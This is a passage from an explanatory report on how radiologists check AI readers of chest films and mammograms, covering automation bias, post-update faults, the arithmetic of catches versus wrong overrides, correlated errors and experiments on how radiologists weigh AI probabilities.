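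Both models are now out of date, so their accuracy matters less than how the readers responded. Newer models should make fewer errors, but their explanations for the remaining ones may be more convincing. The experiment is also a limited guide to checking chest films. Radiologists had already described the images, so GPT-5 did not have to find anything in them. The readers were choosing between diagnoses and did not have to search for something the AI had left out.

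The form of an explanation may matter as much as its quality. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several forms in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases that doctors commonly use, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because radiologists can check reasoning steps against the image more easily than a list.

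### Systematic faults and outages

To catch a systematic fault in an AI reader, a radiologist has to recognise a pattern across many films. At a Scottish breast screening service, an AI reader flagged between 8 and 13 percent of women for recall each month. After a software update on the mammography machines, it flagged between 24 and 39 percent. Nobody had changed the AI, and the human readers' recall rate stayed almost the same.

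Kelly, Wilson and colleagues had a similar problem when they ran Google's mammography AI at two London services without letting it affect patients' care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set its threshold using data from 2016, but the new images came from 2023. The AI flagged 11.3 percent of women for recall at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7 and 10 percent. The AI still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so the problem was the threshold.

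Both faults produced extra false alarms, which people notice quickly. A fault that makes the AI miss more cancers can be much harder to notice. Suppose an update doubles the AI's misses in the example of 10,000 chest films, either because its threshold has become stricter or because it has become worse at telling cancer from harmless shadows.

| State of the AI | Cancers missed | False alarms | Films marked |
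|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Stricter threshold | 20 | 421 | 501 |
| Poorer discrimination | 20 | 990 | 1,070 |

A radiologist who reads 500 films a week would normally see marks on about 54 of them. With the stricter threshold there would be marks on about 25, and anyone who kept count would notice within a week or two. With poorer discrimination the number would hardly change, so the hospital would have to count missed cancers instead. If it investigated whenever there were 16 or more misses in 10,000 films, it would have an 84 percent chance of detecting the fault and about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. But reading 10,000 films would take one radiologist 20 weeks, and the hospital would eventually have to learn of every miss. Kelly and colleagues found that week-to-week variation in the women attending made changes in the AI's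 accuracy hard to detect even across 12 sites.

Radiologists may also be poor at catching AI mistakes that come from the image itself. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that the settings used to take a mammogram affect how well both radiologists and AI read it.

When a hospital finds a fault in its AI software, it has an advantage over Bainbridge's plant because it still has the old films. Staff can run the corrected software on them and ask radiologists to reread the films whose results have changed. To do this efficiently, the hospital needs to have stored the AI's original result and software version with each film. This is a reason to keep the AI's results, even though radiologists in the chest-film experiment followed false alarms slightly less often when they expected the results to be deleted.

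During an outage the AI gives no wrong answers to catch, but radiologists may read worse than usual just after losing it, as those in the CT withdrawal study did. Hospitals also have to plan for cases that the AI cannot process while it is running. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a screening service that replaces its second reader with AI must still be able to call on a human second reader. A partial outage is more dangerous if a film that the software never analysed looks the same on screen as one on which it found nothing, so the display should distinguish between them.

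### Remedies and Bainbridge's caution

Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a computer that fails more often. Having radiologists read the film before they see the AI's result avoids this problem, because the AI's errors stay as rare as before. It should also protect the radiologists' judgement, but the most direct test of this had disappointing results.

Pesapane and colleagues gave breast radiologists deliberately wrong AI recommendations either before or after their own reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When the AI's recommendation came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent). When they read first, they changed a correct opinion to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent). The comparison may even make reading first look better than it is, since the 65 probably include some cases that the radiologists would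 have misread anyway. The doctors in the 2022 chest-film experiment had also opened each film before the advice appeared, though they did not have to commit to a diagnosis.

Reading first still ensures that somebody searches the film, and it records the radiologist's judgement before seeing the AI's output. But changing the order alone doesn't seem to be enough. A department could ask for a second look whenever a radiologist withdraws a finding because the AI did not report it. Some radiologists may also become more confident without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, they usually did so because they trusted it more than their own first judgement.

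Heat maps did better in Pesapane's experiment, reducing errors to 17.8 percent when the AI came first and 17.2 percent when it came second, as AuntMinnieEurope reports. This result is surprising because some heat maps locate disease on chest films badly. The experiment needs repeating with errors that an AI made by itself, because if researchers change a recommendation but keep the original heat map, the mismatch can reveal the error.

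Showing the AI's confidence also helps radiologists spot doubtful answers without adding more of them. In Song's experiment, higher model confidence was associated with better decisions by the readers (odds ratio 3.82). But this doesn't help with a missed nodule unless the software also displays suspicious spots below its threshold, which amounts to lowering the threshold. Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to reduce misses without adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. To do both, an AI must get better at telling cancer from harmless shadows. Otherwise, a lower threshold brings more false alarms, twice as many in the chest-film example. Finding more cancers might justify this, but the radiologist would be working with a less reliable machine, much as Bainbridge feared.

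Warnings are easy to give, but there is little evidence that they work. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, wants radiologists to be more aware of automation bias. The radiologists in the chest-film experiment knew that the AI's AUC was only "higher than 0.85", and wrong results still misled them. A general warning gives a radiologist no reason to doubt one film more than another. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help. However, accountability may have the opposite effect if it means that a lawyer could later see that the radiologist overruled the AI. Bernstein and colleagues suggest this is why radiologists followed more false alarms when they thought the AI's result would stay on file.

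Inserted test cases come closest to what Bainbridge warned against. The scheme described earlier would add four old films a week on which the AI had missed a cancer. The AI would perform no worse on patients' films, but the radiologist would see 4.5 of its misses a week instead of 0.5 and might come to distrust it. The hospital could reduce this risk by telling the radiologist that a film was a test once they have read it, and by regularly reporting how often the AI misses cancers on real patients. It should never falsify the AI's results on a patient's film. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme in a working chest-film department, so a hospital that tries it should check whether its radiologists start to reject more of the AI's correct findings.

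Local audits don't raise the failure rate, because they take place outside the daily reading. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients, since even experienced radiologists may overlook a change after an update. Testing an update to the AI itself is fairly easy, because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored films and list every known cancer that only the old version finds. The stored films would not reveal a fault caused by a new scanner, because they came from the old one. After a scanner change, the hospital needs new films with confirmed diagnoses, which take months to collect. Until then, the number of films the AI marks each day is one of the few early warnings the hospital has.

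## What must be true for the combination to beat both

A radiologist who catches some of the AI's mistakes can still leave patients worse off than the AI alone would have, because the radiologist also overturns some of its correct calls. Whether the hospital gains from pairing them depends on how the mistakes caught weigh against the correct calls overturned, and on whether it compares the pair with the AI alone or the radiologist alone.

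### Better than the radiologist, or better than both

An assistance gain means the radiologist does better with the AI than without it. Complementarity means the pair does better than either the radiologist or the AI alone. In the example of 10,000 chest films, the radiologist alone finds 80 of the 100 cancers and the AI alone finds 90. If they find 84 together, the assistance gain is four cancers, but the hospital would have found six more by reporting the AI's results unchecked.

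An assistance gain is easy to achieve when the AI is the better reader. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, a person can achieve one by always following the AI's advice, which raises the question of why the person is there. There may be good reasons, such as a law that requires a signature, and a hospital that cannot let the AI report alone has no use for a comparison with the AI alone. But an assistance gain doesn't show that the radiologist is a useful check on the AI, and a good deal of radiology research measures only that gain. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed studies that compared radiologists with and without AI, a comparison that cannot establish complementarity by itself.

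A pair can also beat the AI on one measure and lose to it on another. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports a test in which three radiologists checked children's abdominal X-rays for intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, calculated here from the pooled results.

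| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% | 0.73 |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% | 1.81 |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% | 1.42 |

With the AI's help, the radiologists raised far fewer false alarms than the AI did. But they still missed more than half of the affected children, while the AI missed fewer than one in five. Their d′ nearly doubled but remained lower than the AI's. Most of the improvement came from one radiologist, who had raised the most false alarms when reading alone.

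### Catches and wrong overrides

Let *a* be the AI's sensitivity. Let *c* be the catch rate, here the share of the AI's missed cancers that the radiologist finds, and let *o* be the wrong override rate, the share of its correctly reported cancers that the radiologist dismisses. The radiologist keeps a(1 − o) of all the cancers and adds (1 − a)c, so the pair's sensitivity is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c.

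This is higher than *a* only if the radiologist adds more cancers than they throw away, which means

o < c(1 − a)/a.

If an AI finds 90 of 100 cancers and a radiologist catches 30 percent of its misses, the radiologist adds three cancers. The pair then beats the AI alone only if the radiologist dismisses fewer than three of the 90 the AI found, a wrong override rate below 3.3 percent. An assistance gain is much easier to achieve, because the pair finds more than the radiologist's own 80 cancers as long as the wrong override rate stays below 14.4 percent. Between those limits, the pair finds more cancers than the radiologist alone but fewer than the AI alone. The pair that found 84 cancers was in this range, with a wrong override rate of 10 percent.

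If the AI is the weaker reader, the radiologist working alone is harder to beat. Suppose the AI finds 70 of 100 cancers and the radiologist alone finds 80. To do better with the AI, the radiologist would have to catch more than a third of the cancers it misses, even if they never wrongly overrode it.

False alarms have a matching condition. Let *s* be the AI's specificity, *d* the share of its false alarms that the radiologist dismisses, and *w* the share of rightly passed films on which the radiologist adds a new false alarm. The pair's specificity is higher than the AI's if

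w < d(1 − s)/s.

The AI in the example raises 990 false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses half of them can raise new ones on almost 495, or 5.6 percent, of the 8,910 films the AI rightly passed, and the combination will still have fewer false alarms than the AI alone. Staying below that rate is fairly easy for someone who, reading alone, raises a false alarm on only 5 percent of all cancer-free films.

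Both conditions are hard to meet together. Dismissing a mark removes a false alarm if the patient is healthy but misses a cancer if the patient has one, so a radiologist who dismisses marks more freely raises both *d* and *o*. Reporting more findings on unmarked films also raises both *c* and *w*. The radiologist needs a d′ above 1.8 on the marked films to dismiss half of the false alarms while overturning fewer than 3.3 percent of the correct marks. The radiologist in the example has a d′ of 2.49 across all films, but it is probably lower on the marked ones, because a healthy chest that the AI marked is likely to look suspicious to a person too.

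### Why a better AI is harder to check

In the next table, the catch rate stays at 30 percent and only the AI changes. The last column shows the results if the radiologist wrongly overturns 5 percent of the AI's correct calls.

| Cancers the AI finds, of 100 | Wrong override rate must be below | Cancers the pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.5% | 82.0 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 88.5 |
| 95 | 1.6% | 91.8 |
| 99 | 0.3% | 94.4 |

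The same radiologist adds two cancers to the weakest AI's total but removes almost five from the strongest AI's, because a better AI leaves fewer misses to catch and more correct calls to override by mistake. For the combination to beat the 99 percent AI, the radiologist must wrongly override fewer than about one in 330 of its correct calls. Doing that while still dismissing half of the false alarms would require a d′ of 2.7 on the marked films, which is higher than this radiologist's d′ on chest films in general.

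Assuming that the catch rate stays at 30 percent is probably generous as well. As an AI improves, it will tend to pick up the easier cancers it used to miss first, leaving the radiologist the ones behind the heart or a rib. Each improvement brings checking the AI closer to the impossible task Bainbridge described.

When the AI finds 99 percent of cancers, even a perfect checker could find only one more in every 100, so most of the remaining danger comes from radiologists dismissing marks that were correct. A hospital could ask for a second opinion before anyone dismisses a mark, but at the false-alarm rate in the example, that would mean hundreds of second opinions for every 10,000 films.

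### The ceiling set by shared errors

A radiologist will seldom catch a cancer that they would have missed without the AI, so the catch rate has a ceiling, which depends on how far the two readers' errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the radiologist finds 80 percent of the AI's misses just as they find 80 percent of everything else. That is eight of the ten, and the pair could find 98 cancers. But a faint nodule behind the heart is hard for everyone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a standard identity for the share of cases that both parties get wrong:

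e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With miss rates of 20 and 10 percent, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

| Correlation of errors | Cancers both miss | AI misses the radiologist would find | Most the pair could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 98 |
| 0.42 | 7 | 3 | 93 |
| 0.67 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

A catch rate of 30 percent is therefore the best an attentive radiologist could achieve at a correlation of 0.42. The rate can drop further when the AI flags nothing, as happened in the mammography eye-tracking experiment. Guo and colleagues also give a critical correlation above which, they say, no rule based on the two parties' confidence can achieve complementarity. Their formula applies to readers who do little better than guessing, so it is no use for radiologists.

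The only simple way to reach the ceiling, and collect every cancer that either reader finds, is to report every film that either one flags, which also collects both sets of false alarms. With independent errors, the hospital would find 98 cancers and raise about 1,435 false alarms. If it instead lowered the AI's threshold until the AI alone raised that many false alarms, the AI would find about 93 cancers on the bell-curve model, so the radiologist adds about five. If errors have a correlation of 0.42 on both kinds of film, reporting every film that either reader flags finds 93 cancers with about 1,170 false alarms. The AI alone would find about 92 with the same number of false alarms, so the radiologist adds only about one.

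### Different skill and extra information

The radiologist's errors may differ from the AI's because the radiologist interprets the same image differently or knows something the AI was never given. Better training of the AI can erase the radiologist's advantage in skill, but not the advantage of having information the AI lacks.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared how well three radiologists and eight AI readers from a public competition's leaderboard read 500 chest films. All of them saw only the image. On average, the radiologists were no better than the AI readers at recognising atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. But on the 148 films (nearly 30 percent) where all eight AI readers reported atelectasis, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the patients who didn't have it.

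Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these films. That is true of their score, a correlation with the correct answer that is zero for any reader who gives the same answer every time, but it is less clear from the error counts. The published percentages fit a group of 106 films with atelectasis and 42 without. One radiologist would have removed 18 false alarms and lost 17 real cases, another would have removed 8 and lost 7, and the third would have removed 20 and lost 29. The radiologists clearly saw something that the AI readers did not, but giving them the final word on these films would have reduced errors by only one with each of the first two and increased them by nine with the third. The reference standard may also have favoured human judgement, because it was the majority vote of five other radiologists looking at the same films.

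Extra information can be useful even when it comes from the worse reader. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who predicts badly but can observe a fact that the algorithm cannot. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) adds that when people have such information, there is reason to believe that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can make them unnecessary. An old chest film can provide this kind of information. If a nodule looks exactly as it did five years ago, it is very unlikely to be a growing cancer, and a radiologist who knows this can dismiss the AI's mark with little risk of a wrong override. The conditions above require this kind of discrimination, which doesn't take unusual eyesight.

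In at least some systems, radiologists have information that the AI lacks. The report-drafting software in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) saw only the current chest film, at about a quarter of the original resolution, while the radiologists also had the patient's history and previous scans. Connecting the software to the hospital's archive would probably improve the AI's readings, but radiologists would lose this advantage and probably become less useful as checkers.

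Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measured how much radiologists and AI could each add to the other in principle. They used chest films and radiologists' written reports to predict the results of two blood tests, NT-proBNP and troponin, which doctors use to check for heart failure and damage to the heart muscle. All five AI models they tried added information to the reports, and vice versa. A blood test is a more independent standard than another radiologist's opinion. However, the radiologists were not trying to predict blood tests and may have left out signs they had seen, so the result probably overstates how much the AI could add to what they saw.

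### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a radiologist with something to add can lose the benefit by treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it rests on the same image, an error called signal dependence neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy patients. One positive reading means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. Two positive readings mean 83 percent if they are independent. But if half of the doctor's false alarms fall on the same patients as the AI's, two positive readings mean only about 9 percent, so a doctor who treated the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would greatly overestimate the chance of disease.

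Amin and colleagues built a general model of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. The evidence consists of many small cues, each a noisy indication of the truth. The person sees some of them and the AI sees some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A reader with more cues has a higher precision, written τ, which is one divided by the variance of the reader's error. The person knows how precise each reader is but combines the two opinions as if no cue were shared. The pair's expected squared error is then

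1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

τ₀ is the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H is the human's precision and τ_A is the AI's. The human alone has an expected error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). The table sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1 and the overlap to two-thirds, and lower numbers are better.

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Pair that ignores the overlap | Pair that allows for it |
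|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

The weakest AI makes the human slightly worse, because double-counting shared cues does more harm than the few new cues do good. When the AI is as good as the human, the combination beats either one alone, but a somewhat better AI does best alone. A person who allowed for the overlap would have beaten both the AI and the unaided human in all three rows, so in this model the failures come entirely from how the person uses the AI.

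How wide the middle range is depends on the overlap. If less than half of the AI's cues are already known to the human, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.67 in the table. Complementarity becomes impossible at any level of AI precision once the overlap reaches

½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

or 0.75 with these numbers. Below that limit, there is always a point beyond which the AI does better alone, and here it comes at a precision of 1.11. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better.

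Amin and colleagues give two readings of the same X-ray as an example of high overlap. If the overlap for chest films were above the limit, hospitals should use either radiologists or AI alone instead of having radiologists consult an AI. But two readers of one image can use different cues, and the atelectasis and blood-test results suggest that radiologists and AI do. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap to future work. Their model also concerns estimates of a quantity, not yes-or-no findings, and it assumes that people judge each reader's reliability correctly. Experiments on how radiologists revise their beliefs have found other errors as well, which the next part covers.

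### What no rule can guarantee

A hospital might hope to avoid these human errors by combining the two opinions with a fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following whichever party is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that such rules can do worse than the less accurate party, even when both parties are calibrated. A party is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the films it rates as 90 percent likely to show disease do show it. Any fixed rule that never does worse than the less accurate party must essentially always follow the same party.

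| Films | AI's probability of disease | Radiologist's probability | Films with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 10 |

The AI and the radiologist are both calibrated, and each is wrong on 20 of the 150 films. Following whichever is more confident gives 30 errors, and so does averaging their estimates. From calibration, the hospital knows how often the AI is right when it reports 90 percent confidence, but not how often it is right when it reports 90 percent confidence and the radiologist disagrees.

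Complementarity is still possible under the theorem. A hospital that had recorded both readings and the outcomes for these films would see that the reader who gave 20 percent was right in every disagreement, and a rule based on this would make only ten errors. Peng and colleagues identify such joint records as one way out. Independent errors are another, but two readers of the same film can't count on them. Peng and colleagues also allow an exception for certainty, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A radiologist could safely override the AI if the supposed nodule was a button on the patient's shirt, but being 95 percent sure is not enough for a guarantee.

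*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) reaches a related result by modeling the pair's error on each kind of case as a weighted average of the person's error and the AI's. In this model, the pair cannot beat both parties if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the person gives the AI the same weight every time. The averaging assumption is strict, since two people with different evidence about one film can sometimes do better together than either would alone. But the model does rule out a policy of trusting the AI "about 70 percent" on everything.

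It is harder to guarantee that an AI will help when the person using it doesn't know how good it is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) examine when a cautious person can be sure of doing better with an AI's prediction than without it. This is a guarantee of assistance gain only. If the person knows exactly how their own prediction and the AI's relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's prediction helps. Without that knowledge, they can still be sure of a gain if the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and if the AI's prediction is known to have at least some minimum relation to the truth. When the errors tend to go the same way, a guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human. Byun and Wilder found such shared errors when they compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions.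 Radiologists and AI readers probably share errors too, which adds to the case for the local audits described earlier.

### What the experiments found

Experiments in many fields suggest that people and AI together seldom outperform whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons of people, AI and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

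The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the contrast well because they used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
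| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI got 73 percent right with both birds and reviews, so the catch-and-override condition allowed the same number of wrong overrides per catch in each task. People met the condition comfortably with birds and failed it with reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the results, but part of the split may be arithmetic, because a more accurate AI leaves less room for wrong overrides whatever the person's judgement. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also makes combinations look somewhat worse than they are, as the discussion of fair measurement explains.

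The participants ranged from doctors to paid online volunteers, and the results varied enormously, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular radiology department. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as radiologists usually do. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment was a single session with no practice and no feedback on the right answers, and the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. The combination scored 0.12 above the better party in those conditions and 0.17 below it in the others,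 though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also gave explanations, at 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

If Berger and colleagues are right, the discouraging average result may still apply to chest films, because radiologists get very little feedback. Their daily practice resembles the experiments that gave no feedback, unless the department adds test films from its archive.

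Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. Because the analysis covers only generative AI, it is more relevant to software that drafts reports than to software that scores or marks a film. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

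## How radiologists weigh an AI's opinion against their own

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists reading chest films did not become more accurate on average when given an AI reader that was better than most of them. The radiologists appear to have given the AI too little weight and to have treated its opinion as independent of their own. Amin and colleagues' model of double counting includes only the second error, because it assumes that people know how reliable each reader is but ignore the overlap between them.

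### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The films came from 324 patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the film alone or with the AI's output, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 design called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest films and used only the image. It gave a probability for each finding and did not mark the film.

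For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely it was, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a white patch where something has replaced the air in the lung) and any abnormality of the heart or mediastinum. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York supplied the reference standard, using both the film and the patient's history.

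The radiologists took part in one of three ways. A group of 159 each read films from 60 patients, 15 in each of four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, each read films from 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 each read films from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare a radiologist's opinions of the same film with and without the AI, which they needed to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave the AI's opinion.

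The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with an unaided radiologist's had an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86 percent of them. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI's probability did not reflect, and someone who combined the two opinions ideally would have outperformed either alone.

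Agarwal and colleagues measured the gap between each radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, counted as 0 or 1. If a radiologist gives a 30 percent chance to a finding that the panel rejects, the gap is 0.30. The average gap was 0.226 when radiologists had only the film. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4 percent. The AI raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the true effect could be zero but is unlikely to be an improvement of more than about 2 percent. Readings with the AI also took 4 percent longer.

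The radiologists gave the AI's opinion some weight. When they could see its output, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent.

Some of these results depend on the choice of standard. When the researchers replaced the panel with the consensus of other participants, the AI beat only 43 to 48 percent of the radiologists. The benefit of clinical history disappeared when those other participants had seen only the film, so part of the benefit may have come from helping radiologists agree with a panel that had read the same notes. The disappointing result for AI assistance varied less, with an average effect ranging from 3 percent better to 9 percent worse across the alternative standards.

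### Where the advice helped and where it hurt

The average combines gains on some films with losses on others. When the AI put the chance of a finding below 20 percent, radiologists who saw that figure came closer to the panel's verdict. When the AI gave a middling probability, they moved further from the verdict and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Few films had a probability above 80 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about how radiologists perform when the AI is confident that a finding is present.

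Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the radiologist's own estimate without the AI. The AI's advice helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This is weaker evidence than sorting by the AI's probability, because a radiologist's estimate varies from one reading to the next. A radiologist who says 5 percent on one reading will tend to go higher on the next, and one who says 50 percent will tend to go lower. Since most films do not show the finding, the increase looks like harm and the decrease looks like help, and both would occur to some extent without any AI. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that number stays the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

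The radiologists must sometimes have adjusted their estimates too far or in the wrong direction, because seeing the AI's reading made them do worse on films where it was unsure. A person who combines evidence correctly can't do worse on average by seeing more of it, since they can disregard what is useless. Giving the AI too little weight would not cause losses either. A radiologist who should move from 20 to 60 percent but stops at 32 has still moved closer to the right answer.

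### Two mistakes on one film

The researchers' explanation uses odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that AI output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. If the radiologist's opinion and the AI's are independent, the correct final odds are the radiologist's own odds multiplied by the AI's likelihood ratio. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, and each part can have a weight:

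log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's output (b) and their own opinion (d). Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's output less weight than it deserves relative to their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an airspace opacity, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the two opinions are independent, the final odds should be 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. With the estimated weights, the ratio of 6 counts as only 6^0.26, or about 1.6, and the radiologist ends up at 32 percent.

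But the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same film. Suppose both have detected the same hazy patch, and the radiologist has already allowed for it in the 20 percent estimate. Among all patients, the AI might give this middling score to 30 percent of those with an opacity and only 5 percent of those without, a ratio of 6. But nearly all the films on which this radiologist would say 20 percent show something hazy. Among these, the AI might give the same score to 50 percent of patients without an opacity and only 40 percent of those with one, because many of the rest with an opacity would get a higher score. The ratio is then 0.8, so the AI's middling score is weak evidence against an opacity. The radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 20 percent to 17 percent, but raised it to 32 percent.

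| | AI's evidence is all new (ratio 6) | Allowing for what the radiologist saw (ratio 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 60% | 17% |
| Radiologist with the estimated weights | 32% | 32% |
| Radiologist who gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap | 60% | 60% |

The radiologist gives the same answer in both columns because signal dependence neglect means treating the two situations alike. The table also shows why telling radiologists to trust the AI more may not help. This corrects the error in the first column but makes the error in the second much larger, because automation neglect was limiting the error from double counting.

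### How good the evidence is for each mistake

The best evidence of double counting comes from films on which the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent. Radiologists reported higher probabilities when they could see the AI's output, though combining it correctly with their own reading would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the model, one in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, and two in which they allow for it. The first fit best, with a misfit score of 3 compared with about 30 for each of the others.

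Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The data therefore also don't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists simply report the higher of the AI's probability and their own, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed finding.

In another test, the researchers compared the AI's evidence taken at face value with how much it should count given the radiologist's own reading. The table shows how the average deviation changed when radiologists saw the AI's output, and how it would have changed for an ideal user. Negative numbers are improvements.

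| What the AI's evidence was really worth | Share of readings | Change for radiologists | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least its face value | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Less than its face value, same direction | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| The opposite of its face value | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The three changes for radiologists, weighted by each group's share of the readings, add up to +0.002, so the gains on a quarter of the readings roughly cancel the losses on the rest. The ideal user improves by 0.077, about a third of the usual deviation. The groups depend partly on the radiologists' unaided answers, so the inconsistency between readings described above may exaggerate the differences.

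Part of the ideal user's advantage also comes from correcting the radiologists' overestimates, which is unrelated to the AI. The radiologists put the average chance of a finding at 23 percent, but the panel found one in about 15 percent of cases. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after converting the radiologists' own probabilities into the rates at which the panel had confirmed them. The model that leaves out the overlap still fitted best by a wide margin, but the weights changed to 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist.

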